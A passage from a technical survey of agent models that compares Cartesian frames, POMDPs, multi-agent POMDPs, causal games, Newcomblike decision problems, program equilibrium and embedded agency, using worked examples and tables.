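| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then reverse Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef cannot observe the second digit in this frame. An observable fact can't vary within a column, but in the column where Zoe copies the first digit, the second digit is 0 in the top half and 1 in the bottom half. Yet Yosef sees the second digit before picking the third. The frame treats his picks of the first and third digits as a single choice, and he sees the second digit only after picking the first.

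To separate the two picks, we externalise the first digit, which hands Yosef's first pick to the environment. The top four rows form one group and the bottom four another. The environment now chooses the group as well as Zoe's rule, and Yosef chooses one row from each group in advance. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 options and 2 × 4 = 8 columns. The columns come in identical pairs, because once the first digit is 0, for example, copying it is the same as picking 0. Removing the duplicates leaves a 16 × 4 frame with one column for each possible pair of opening digits. Here are four of its rows:

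| Rule for the third digit | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| Always 1 | 001 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
| Copy the second digit | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| Copy the first digit | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |

The 16 rows contain every way of choosing a third digit after each opening, so Yosef can observe the second digit. For instance, he can use the third row to pick 1 when the second digit is 1 and 0 otherwise.

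Taking the choice of the first digit away from Yosef doubles the number of options. In the original frame, he had already settled the first digit, so "start with 0 and copy the first digit" was the same option as "0, then 0". Now the environment settles it, so a rule for the third digit has to cover both possible values of the first.

### Less control, more observation

The general definition uses partitions, which sort the possible worlds into groups that don't overlap, such as those that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1. To represent a moment in time, we group worlds that have the same history up to that moment. For a frame C and partitions V and T of its worlds, V is observable in C after time T if V is observable in the frame we get by externalising T. In the example, V is the second digit and T is the first.

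A sequence of moments gives a sequence of finer and finer partitions. The first puts all the worlds in one group, and the last puts each world in its own. In Rohin Shah's chess example, Alice can't observe Bob's first move in her frame at the start of the game, because her own first move can't depend on it. Once we externalise her first move, Bob's first move becomes observable.

*Time in Cartesian Frames* proves that as time advances, an agent never gains a controllable fact and never loses an observable one. There are 256 possible facts about a three-digit binary number, since each fact is a set of some of the eight worlds. For Yosef, the numbers are:

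| Digits externalised | Yosef's options | Observable facts | Controllable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 162 |
| First | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| First two | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| All three | 1 | 256 | 0 |

Externalising the second digit makes no difference, because that choice was never Yosef's. In the frame, the second digit is also observable as soon as Yosef has picked the first, even though Zoe hasn't chosen it yet. "Observable after time T" therefore means that all the choices the agent still has after T can depend on something, even if the agent hasn't seen it by then.

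The earlier Yosef could control anything the later Yosef can. Suppose the later Yosef has an option that ensures some fact whatever the environment does. That option contains a row for each first digit, and every row ensures the fact, so the earlier Yosef could have chosen one of them. The same argument applies to preventing a fact.

For observation, suppose the agent could observe a fact S before we externalised anything. To show that it still can, take any two later options, a and b, each of which contains one row for every group. We need a later option that acts as a when S holds and as b otherwise, and we can build it one group at a time. Because the earlier agent could observe S, it had a row c that matches a's row for the group when S holds and b's row otherwise. In every column, c gives the same world as one of those two rows, and both rows agree about everything that defines the group,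 so c belongs to the group too. Taking one such row from each group gives the option we need.

*Time in Cartesian Frames* calls time "a sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control in exchange for being able to condition on the world. This depends on Garrabrant's choosing an updateless view, in which time separates possible worlds but never removes them. If we instead delete the worlds that time has ruled out, control can increase, as it does for the traveller when we delete the meteor column. In the updateless sequence, that column stays and the traveller never gains control of anything. Garrabrant considers the updateless view better motivated.

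### Where the times come from

The modeller still supplies the partitions. The definition accepts any partition as a time, and the theorem holds for every sequence of increasingly fine partitions, including those that reverse the order of events. A decline in control and a rise in observation therefore can't show that a sequence follows the real order of events. The worlds must also be detailed enough to express the times. If they recorded only how many 1s the number contains, no partition could separate them by first digit.

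The frame does give different results for different orders, though. Suppose we externalise Yosef's third digit before the first. The option "0, then copy Zoe" gives a third digit that depends on what Zoe does, and no other option matches that digit in every column, so it is in a group by itself. The environment then settles Yosef's first digit along with the third. Yosef is left with four options, controls nothing, and can observe only the third digit. The second digit becomes observable only when we externalise it too, and by then Yosef has one option left. In the true order, Yosef can observe the second digit while still having a real choice. So a frame can help to compare orders, but someone has to propose them first.

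In a comment on the post, Garrabrant suggests deriving the order rather than assuming it, by listing all the pairs of partitions where part of the agent can choose the first while observing the second. For example, Yosef can choose both digits while observing nothing, or choose only the third while observing the first two. The more an agent chooses, the less it can observe while choosing, and Garrabrant thinks the boundary of what is possible "looks a lot like time". He doesn't develop this into a definition in the comment.

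Garrabrant also writes that much of the purpose of Cartesian frames is connected to time, that the posts have barely touched the subject, and that their treatment of it is "my favorite at the moment, but I am uncertain". Another comment suggests that a single definition might cover both facts that become observable with time and those that become observable when we coarsen the worlds. A reader replied that the two seem very different in the prime-number example, where leaving the temperature out of the worlds makes primality observable. If we keep the temperature and externalise it, the AI can condition on primality when it is hot, but when it is cool it still has no option that gives the right answer for both kinds of number.

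Garrabrant returned to time in a later framework, finite factored sets. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, introduces it with a chess player whose move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, while the reply depends on the move. The framework is meant to model such dependencies without taking belief or agency as basic.

Garrabrant is more worried about logical uncertainty. An agent is logically uncertain when it hasn't worked out everything that follows from what it knows. For example, an AI may not know whether 8,051 is prime until it does the calculation. But 8,051 is 83 × 97, so there is no possible world in which it is prime. In a frame built from possible worlds, 8,051 is therefore not prime in any cell, and the AI counts as observing this before it has calculated anything. We could add a column in which 8,051 is prime, but the worlds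 in it would be impossible. Garrabrant calls connecting Cartesian frames with logical uncertainty "a major open problem".

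## Other agents, teams and parts of an agent

A POMDP has only one agent, so the modeller must treat everyone else as part of the environment. Suppose Alice is listening for the tiger and Bob is standing at the same two doors. Whenever Bob opens one, the tiger moves to a random door. The modeller can include Bob in the POMDP's transition function as a fixed chance that the tiger moves while Alice listens.

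*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) sets this chance at 10 per cent per step for each door. Two sounds from the left then raise Alice's belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.953 instead of 0.970, because Bob may have moved the tiger between the two sounds. Her expected reward for opening the right-hand door therefore falls from 6.7 to 4.8.

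This is correct if Bob really opens doors at random. But suppose Bob listens until he has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. He can't open a door in the first two steps, so Alice's belief should be 0.970 after all. On the third step he probably will open one. If Alice has heard the tiger on the left twice, the probabilities for Bob's third action are:

| | Opens left | Listens | Opens right |
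|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as fixed noise | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Bob waiting for a lead of two | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

If Alice listens a third time, there is about a three-in-four chance that Bob opens a door and makes her knowledge useless. No fixed probability can represent both the safe start and this sudden risk. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add that Alice can't learn anything about Bob in such a model, because the transition function stays the same no matter how long they play.

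### A team that shares a reward

A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has several agents, each with its own actions and observations. Their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state and of what each agent observes. All agents receive the same reward. As Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain, the model assumes that someone works out the best joint policy centrally and gives each agent its part.

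Suppose Alice and Bob can't talk, and each independently hears one sound with 85 per cent accuracy. Each can then press a button for one of the doors or do nothing. The team scores 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and 0 if both doors stay shut.

If a door opens only when both Alice and Bob press for it, each should press for the door away from the sound they heard. A door then opens only if they heard the same side, and the expected reward is about 5. Telling each other what they heard would not increase it. But if either of them can open a door alone, the best joint policy is to do nothing, for a reward of 0. Hearing one sound gives Alice a belief of only 0.85, and she can't check whether Bob heard the same thing. So the value of pressing for her depends on what Bob would do after each sound he might have heard, and the same is true for Bob.

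This dependence makes planning much harder. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved that deciding whether a team can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions, which may be exponentially long, can be checked in exponential time. No algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time. The same question for a single agent is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can answer it with polynomial memory, though it may need exponential time.

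A planner for one agent can save memory by considering one sequence of observations at a time. It calculates the belief at the end of the sequence, finds the best action and records its value. This doesn't work for a team, because Alice must do the same thing after hearing "left" whether Bob heard "left" or "right", so the planner can't choose the best action for each pair of sequences separately. In general, it must write out a complete policy for each agent before it can evaluate either. With two possible sounds, a policy for 20 steps covers more than a million sequences. If all observations were public, the agents would share one belief state, and the team would be an ordinary POMDP agent.

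### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

A Dec-POMDP describes the team from outside, and its agents can't have conflicting aims. An interactive POMDP, proposed by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, takes one agent's point of view. The state hidden from Alice now has two parts, the state of the world and a model of Bob. The model can be simple, such as "Bob chooses at random" or "Bob waits for a lead of two", or it can treat Bob as a rational agent with his own beliefs and rewards.

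For example, suppose Alice knows that Bob started with a belief of 0.5 and has listened once, as she has. She heard the tiger on the left. Her new belief covers both the tiger's location and what Bob now believes about it:

| | Bob's belief in left is 0.85 | Bob's belief in left is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

The rows add up to 0.85 and 0.15, which are the beliefs she would have in the original problem. The columns show that Bob probably agrees with her.

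Updating this belief takes two steps that an ordinary POMDP doesn't need. First, Alice must use her models of Bob to predict his action, since it also affects the tiger. Then, for each thing Bob might observe, she must work out how his belief would change. To preserve the agents' autonomy, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that she can't see his belief directly or alter it except through what he observes. In their version of the tiger problem, Alice may also hear a door creak, which indicates with 90 per cent accuracy whether Bob opened a door and which one.

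Bob may be modelling Alice too. Her belief is then about his belief about her belief, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that, in general, one can only approximate such a belief, by calculating more and more levels of the nesting.

Building beliefs from the bottom up stops the regress. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent as noise, so it is an ordinary POMDP agent. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent can also consider level-1 models, and so on. If there are at most M models at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, planning at level 3 means solving about a thousand.

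The cut-off keeps the noise assumption but moves it down to level 0. If Alice is at level 1, all her models of Bob as a rational agent assume that he treats her as noise, so she will misjudge him if he is reasoning about her. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that an agent at any finite level may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. They also explain that no agent can be optimal without limit, because it would have to model the other agent's model of itself, which leads to a self-reference problem like the one behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

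In the tiger example, an agent at level 1 does at least as well as one that treats the other agent as noise, and usually better. But the level 1 agent already knows everything about the other agent except its belief. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of having an accurate model, but doesn't address the harder problem of finding one.

### Equilibrium as an assumption

Game theory gives each player separate payoffs, so it can describe rivals as well as teammates. The payoffs alone don't determine what anyone will do, because each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore usually assume a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own policy.

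Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about causality in games*, use the example of a worker who hopes to be hired by a firm. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. The firm sees only whether the worker went. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. There are three kinds of equilibrium:

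| Who goes to university | Chance of a job with university | Chance of a job without | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Half of hard workers | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Everybody | 1 | anything from 0 to 0.6 | 3.5 |

In the second kind, a hard worker gets 4 with or without a degree, and so is willing to choose at random. A lazy worker gets 3 with a degree and 4 without one. Only a third of the applicants without a degree are hard-working, which leaves the firm indifferent between hiring and rejecting them.

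Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi raise two objections to using equilibrium as a guide to action. First, there may be several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them, as there are here. Second, an equilibrium policy is right only if the other players follow their own equilibrium policies. For example, a worker who follows the third equilibrium and goes to university wastes the fee if the firm is hiring everyone.

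Interactive POMDPs avoid both problems by having the agent respond to what it expects the others to do. But its choice then depends on its initial beliefs about them, which the modeller must supply. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave open whether a group of such agents would settle into an equilibrium, and if so which one.

### Changing a game before or after the players choose

Suppose a law forces every worker to go to university. Its effect depends on whether the firm learns about the law before deciding how to hire. Hammond and colleagues introduce causal games to distinguish these two cases.

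A causal game is a diagram with a variable for each chance event, decision and payoff, joined by arrows from causes to effects. For each decision, Hammond and colleagues add a variable for the rule the player uses to make it. An intervention on a decision happens after the players have fixed their rules, so the other players' rules stay the same. An intervention on a rule happens before that, so the other players can adjust their rules in response. The modeller also has to specify how players select rules. If each player's rule is a best response to the others', the results in this game are the Nash equilibria in the table above.

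To find the effect of the law when the firm doesn't know about it, we keep the firm's policy from each equilibrium and send every worker to university:

- In the first kind of equilibrium, nobody was going, so the firm's policy towards graduates could be anything. If it hires them with probability q, the worker gets 5q − 1.5 on average, which lies between −1.5 and 3.5.
- In the other two kinds, the firm hires every graduate, so the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

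If the firm does know, it infers that half of all graduates are now hard-working. Hiring them earns it 0.5 on average and rejecting them loses 0.5. It therefore hires them, and the worker gets exactly 3.5. The same method works for a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament.

| Worker's average payoff | Firm has already fixed its policy | Firm knows in advance |
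|---|---|---|
| Everyone must go | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery decides | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

For the law that takes the firm by surprise, Hammond and colleagues give only the values −1.5 and 3.5. These are the ends of the range, and every value between them is also possible because q can be anything from 0 to 1. When a game has several equilibria, the answer to a causal question is therefore a set of values. Narrowing it down requires a further assumption about which equilibrium the players reach.

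Structural causal games can also be used to work out what would have happened if something had been different. They put all the randomness into separate background variables, so the modeller can learn about these from what did happen and then replay the game with a change. Suppose the second equilibrium holds and a worker did not go to university. This worker is lazy with probability 2/3, so would have got 3.33 on average by going, slightly less than the 3.5 for a worker about whom we know nothing. The modeller has to specify how a player's random choices would carry over to the changed game, because the players' policies alone don't determine this.

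### Restricted versions of an agent

The models above start with a list of agents, each with its own moves. Even effectivity functions, which assign powers to groups, need a fixed list of players. Cartesian frames need no such list, and two frames over the same possible worlds can describe a football team and one of its players, or two committees that share a member.

Committing is one way to get a smaller agent from a larger one. Committing to a fact S deletes every row that does not lie entirely inside S. For the sighted traveller, committing to carry an umbrella leaves only the row "always carry", and committing to leave it at home leaves only the row for never carrying it. Both commitments delete the two conditional policies, because neither policy guarantees either outcome.

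The sum of two frames goes in the other direction and describes an agent that can choose which of two agents to be. For frames C and D, the sum has:

- every option of C's agent and every option of D's agent
- an environment option (e, f) for each e in C's environment and f in D's
- the world a · e if the agent chooses an option a from C, and b · f if it chooses an option b from D

We can try to rebuild the blind traveller by adding the version committed to carrying an umbrella to the version committed to leaving it at home.

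| | Rain | Sun | Rain only with umbrella | Rain only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns | ns | nr |

The last two columns, in which the weather depends on whether the traveller has an umbrella, were not in the original frame. They would belong there if the environment were another player who could see the traveller's choice or read the plan behind it. The sum includes them because nothing in the two small frames rules them out.

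Garrabrant therefore allows the modeller to delete columns from a sum, provided that deleting either version's rows would still leave a frame equivalent to the other version. In the umbrella example, seven of the 16 subsets of the four columns pass this test, and one of the seven gives the blind traveller's frame. So an agent's committed versions limit which frame can describe the whole agent, but they don't determine it.

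### Members of a team

The tensor of two frames describes a team that controls both agents at once. An option for the team is a pair (a, b), one option for each member. The environment options are more complicated, because each member is part of the other's environment. An environment for the team consists of two functions. One, h, specifies which column the first member faces for each choice b by the second. The other, g, specifies which column the second member faces for each choice a by the first. The two functions must agree about the result:

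a · h(b) = b · g(a) for every a and b

The left side is a world from the first member's frame and the right side is a world from the second's. Pairs of functions are left out if the two sides differ anywhere.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of subagent along these lines. An additive subagent is a restricted version of an agent, with fewer options than the whole agent, like a traveller who has made a commitment. A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team, like the football player, and each of its options determines less of the outcome than an option of the whole agent does.

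Alice's dinner, from the discussion of boundaries, shows the difference. If she commits to eating out, her options are pizza and noodles, and she can still ensure that she eats pizza. Curry and soup are no longer possible. Externalising the choice between cooking and eating out instead gives a team member, the part of Alice that picks a meal for each case. It still has four options, and all four meals remain possible. It can't ensure pizza, because its teammate, the part of Alice that chooses whether to cook, may choose cooking.

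The two kinds can be combined. Suppose some children could play baseball or football, and they choose baseball. The group that plays baseball is a restricted version of the original group, and the pitcher is a member of that restricted version. Garrabrant proves that every subagent can be obtained by first restricting the whole agent and then taking a member of the result, though either step may change nothing.

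Frames can describe overlapping agents, but the tensor can't combine them into a team. Suppose Alice and Bob form one committee, Bob and Carol form another, and the worlds record how each person votes. One committee has an option that ensures Bob votes yes, and the other has one that ensures he votes no. No world is consistent with both options, so the tensor has no columns.

### Alice, Bob and the button

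Rohin Shah gives an example in which even two separate members don't determine their team. Alice and Bob can each press a big red button, and the worlds record only whether anyone pressed it. Alice's frame is:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | pressed | pressed |
| Don't press | pressed | not pressed |

Bob's frame is the same with the names swapped. If nobody else is involved, the team's frame has four options and a single column, and the team fully controls the button.

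To find the tensor, we look for functions g and h that agree. If Alice presses, the result is "pressed" whatever Bob does, so Bob must face the column in which Alice presses. The same holds for Alice if Bob presses. If neither presses, Alice and Bob must both face the column with "pressed" or both face the other column. So only two of the 16 pairs of functions agree everywhere.

| | First environment | Second environment |
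|---|---|---|
| Both press | pressed | pressed |
| Only Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Only Bob presses | pressed | pressed |
| Neither presses | not pressed | pressed |

In the second environment, somebody else has pressed the button. As Shah explains, Alice's frame shows that something outside her can press it, but not that only Bob can. There might be a third person, Charlie. A team that faces the extra column can ensure that the button is pressed but can't prevent it. We can't tell from the individual frames alone whether the team controls the button.

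The ambiguity disappears if the worlds record who pressed. Alice's frame then becomes:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | both | Alice only |
| Don't press | Bob only | nobody |

If neither Alice nor Bob presses the button, Alice's frame allows "Bob only" or "nobody", and Bob's allows "Alice only" or "nobody", so the only world they share is "nobody". Each of the other three combinations also leaves one shared world, so the tensor has a single column and is exactly the team's frame. If Charlie could also press the button, both frames would include extra worlds.

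Coarse worlds can leave much more open than this. Suppose Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to hold a party, and the majority wins. If the worlds list the votes, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames, which represents them as a team, has two columns, one for each way Luke can vote. If the worlds record only whether the party happens, the tensor has six distinct columns. In one, Jack's vote alone decides whether the party happens, and in another, it happens however Jack and Kate vote. Both columns are possible under other voting systems, and at this level of detail Jack's and Kate's frames don't determine which system is in use.

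### What players want

Because frames leave out preferences, Alice's frame gives no reason to expect either her or Bob to press the button. Defining a Nash equilibrium for a frame requires adding payoffs.

The lack of preferences also affects what counts as control. In one column of a frame for the worker in the job market, the worker is hard-working and the firm rejects everyone, so the worker can't ensure getting a job. But rejecting everyone loses the firm 0.5 on average, whatever workers do, while hiring everyone earns it 0.5. A firm that cares about its payoff will never reject everyone, and in two of the three kinds of equilibrium the worker is certain to be hired. The modeller could delete the columns in which the firm rejects everyone, but the reason to do so comes from the firm's payoffs, which are not in the frame.

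If a modeller adds payoffs for both players and probabilities for the worker's temperament, the frame becomes a game in normal form. The modeller can then look for its equilibria, but the job market game would still have three kinds of equilibrium to choose from.

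## Environments that predict or contain the agent

In Newcomb's problem, the environment depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor is very reliable and has already made its prediction.

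Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, shrink the amounts to $10 and $1:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

Two-boxing earns 1 more than one-boxing, whatever the opaque box contains. But if the predictor is always right, one-boxers get 10 and two-boxers get 1. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, because the choice can't change what is already in the box. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing, because one-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is full.

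### A predictor in a decision process

A modeller can put the boxes into a POMDP in two ways. The first is to make the contents part of the starting state, with a fixed probability q that the opaque box is full. One-boxing then earns 10q on average and two-boxing earns 10q + 1, so the agent should two-box, and the prediction plays no part. The second is to make the reward depend directly on the act. If the predictor is right with probability α, one-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. With the original amounts, the threshold is 0.5005.

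The second model leaves out the fact that the prediction came first. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) accept this model for a predictor that forecasts the act itself, provided the agent can't randomise unpredictably. But they are more interested in a predictor that knows the agent's policy, perhaps from its source code, but not how the agent's random choices will turn out. A POMDP cannot represent such a predictor, because T and R depend on the act and not on how likely the agent was to take it.

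The second example, Death in Damascus, shows that no choice of T and R avoids this problem. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is waiting in one of the two cities. Surviving is worth 10. Death predicts the traveller's policy and picks each city with the same probability as the traveller does. A traveller who stays with probability p therefore expects 20p(1 − p), which is 0 for either pure policy and 5 for tossing a fair coin. In a one-step POMDP, a mixed policy's expected reward is the weighted average of the pure policies' expected rewards, so if both pure policies earn 0, every mixture does too.

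A game tree can represent a predictor of this kind if it allows absentmindedness. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the agent once and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. The agent then chooses twice, first as the copy and then in reality, without knowing which choice it is making, so both positions are in one information set. If it one-boxes with probability p, its expected payoff is

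10p² + 11p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 9p

which is greatest when it always one-boxes. Even an agent that takes its other choice as given has a reason to one-box here. With probability 1/2 it is the copy, and one-boxing adds 10 to the final payoff. With probability 1/2 it is the real agent, and one-boxing loses 1.

### What a learning agent settles on

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as one where transitions and rewards depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. In their example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers don't know which it chose, careful driving will probably turn out better. But once they learn that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut these cars off more often, which would reduce the advantage of driving carefully.

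A value-based learner keeps an estimate of how good each act is in each state, updates the estimate after trying the act, and increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate. Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly and has almost settled on one-boxing. The opaque box is nearly always full, so on the rare occasions when the agent tries two-boxing, it gets 11 instead of 10. Its estimate for two-boxing rises above its estimate for one-boxing, and it starts to two-box more often. The predictor then leaves the box empty more often. Both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays 1 higher, and the agent ends up two-boxing for a reward of 1.

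Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agent's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every act the agent takes is the best act given that the agent follows that policy. The best policy may or may not be ratifiable:

| Problem | Ratifiable policies | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box |
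| Death in Damascus | stay half the time | stay half the time |
| Death in Damascus, but dying in Aleppo is worth 5 | flee two-thirds of the time | flee two-thirds of the time |
| Matching a copy's choice (2 for both choosing a, 1 for both choosing b) | always a, always b, or a one-third of the time | always a |

Every Newcomblike process has a ratifiable policy if its transitions and rewards vary continuously with the agent's policy, but a learner may never reach one. Many learners take the act that looks best except for a small, shrinking chance of exploring. They can't converge in Death in Damascus, because they would have to choose evenly between the cities, which they never do. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts where a learner that shifts its preferences more gradually almost surely fails to converge. The problem's only ratifiable policy is to choose evenly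 among the acts, but near that policy, learning tends to push the agent further away.

An agent that stops exploring can keep one-boxing because it no longer finds out that two-boxing would earn more. But it does so by luck, and could just as easily have settled on a worse policy.

Aryal and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent compare whole policies instead of acts. Their agent calculates the expected reward for each probability of one-boxing, taking the predictor's response into account, and one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. The agent starts out knowing the payoffs and the accuracy, so the result shows that comparing policies works when the agent already knows how the environment responds to them, but not how an agent could learn this.

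An environment can also simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent can do well on average across many such environments only by reflecting on itself, and proposes using a set of them to measure self-reflection.

### Two frames for the same boxes

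Garrabrant and colleagues mention a matrix for Newcomb's problem whose two columns are the possible contents of the opaque box. As a Cartesian frame, it has the same shape as the blind traveller's:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | full, took one | empty, took one |
| Two-box | full, took both | empty, took both |

In this "contents frame", the agent can neither control nor observe whether the box is full. But we could also write a "predictor frame", whose only column is a predictor that is always right:

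| | Accurate predictor |
|---|---|
| One-box | full, took one |
| Two-box | empty, took both |

Here the agent controls whether the box is full. If we add the payoffs, two-boxing is better in every column of the contents frame, but one-boxing is better by 10 to 1 in the predictor frame.

Both satisfy the definition, which requires only a function from pairs of options to worlds. We can get either of them by deleting columns from a larger frame that lists the rules the predictor might follow. With payoffs in the cells, it is:

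| | Always fill | Never fill | Fill for one-boxers | Fill for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Keeping only the columns "always fill" and "never fill" gives the contents frame, and keeping only "fill for one-boxers" gives the predictor frame. If the modeller keeps all three columns and assigns them probabilities, one-boxing is better when "fill for one-boxers" has a probability above 0.1. (This is the same threshold as before, because a predictor that follows this rule a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses is right 55 per cent of the time.) A causal decision theorist would object to including that column at all, because the box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and the theory of frames does not settle whether it should be included.

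Externalising the contents of the box makes the disagreement clearer, because it describes the agent after the predictor has acted. The contents frame doesn't change, so the agent still has both options. In the predictor frame, one-boxing and two-boxing fall into separate groups of one option each, so the agent has no choice left. An option in the predictor frame is therefore a settled disposition that the predictor can read, whereas an option in the contents frame is a free act after the prediction. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* allows both frames because it treats any boundary between agent and environment as one way of dividing up the world.

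The clash between control and observation returns if both boxes are transparent. Suppose an accurate predictor fills the $10 box if and only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. The agent now needs a plan for each thing it might see:

| Choice on seeing the box full | Choice on seeing it empty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | either | full, took one: 10 |
| Two-box | One-box | empty, took one: 0 |
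| Two-box | Two-box | empty, took both: 1 |

The agent controls whether the box is full, so by Garrabrant's theorem it can't observe whether it is full, even though it is looking at the box. This definition of observation is strict, but it fits something odd about the situation, which is that an agent that plans to take both boxes if it sees the $10 box full will never see it full.

Garrabrant raises a related puzzle in a comment on *Time in Cartesian Frames*. An agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and must then choose what to do, but its choice helps determine whether it receives the proof. Garrabrant suspects that such a proof can't fully be a true input, and that deciding how to respond to it comes "earlier" in some logical sense than the proof itself. Cartesian frames have no definition of logical time, so this remains a hope for the theory.

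### Players who read each other's programs

The predictor can also be another player. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the police have arrested a woman and her clone. Each gets five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing is better for each whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess.

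Now suppose that each player submits a program to choose for her, and that each program can read the other's text first. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this setting in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs that neither player would gain by replacing. Take a program, the "matcher", that stays silent if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise confesses. The table shows how many years the row player gets:

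| | Matcher | Always confess | Always stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Always confess | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always stay silent | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If both players submit matchers, they get one year each. If one player submits anything else, the other's matcher confesses, and the player who switched gets at least five years. So two matchers are in equilibrium, although the players meet only once. Two programs that always confess are also in equilibrium, so access to each other's programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

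The normal form can easily represent programs that read each other's source code, because its rows and columns can be programs and its cells already reflect what each program learns by reading the other. But programs that check whether the other's text matches their own are fragile, because one extra space makes a program count as different even if it behaves in exactly the same way. Checking the other program's behaviour would avoid this, but if each program does so by simulating the other, Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and neither ever finishes. Interactive POMDPs prevent this kind of regress by cutting it off at a fixed level.

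### An agent whose world contains its equals

The same regress affects AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the acts with the highest expected discounted reward.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object in *Embedded Agency* that models of this kind treat the agent as if it acted on the world from outside. A real agent is a physical system whose parts can change or work against each other, and its model of the world has to fit inside that world. AIXI can predict that a falling weight will crush a computer, but it can't represent the damage to its own reasoning, because that reasoning isn't part of any environment it considers. POMDPs and Cartesian frames also make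 the environment a function that takes the agent's choice as an input, so neither describes what the agent is made of.

AIXI's hypotheses also exclude any environment that contains another AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that no program can approximate AIXI's behaviour in the way those hypotheses require. AIXI therefore lacks the "grain of truth" that the main guarantee for Bayesian prediction requires, which is a positive probability for the true environment. An agent with a grain of truth makes predictions that converge to the true probabilities, even if the environment contains other agents that are still learning, but without one its predictions may never converge.

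Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each works out the best policy given their list. If Bob's policy isn't on Alice's list, we can add it, but this changes Alice's beliefs and may change her best policy. Her new policy may not be on Bob's list, and adding it there may change Bob's policy. The lists have to be rich enough from the start to include the policies that are best given those same lists.

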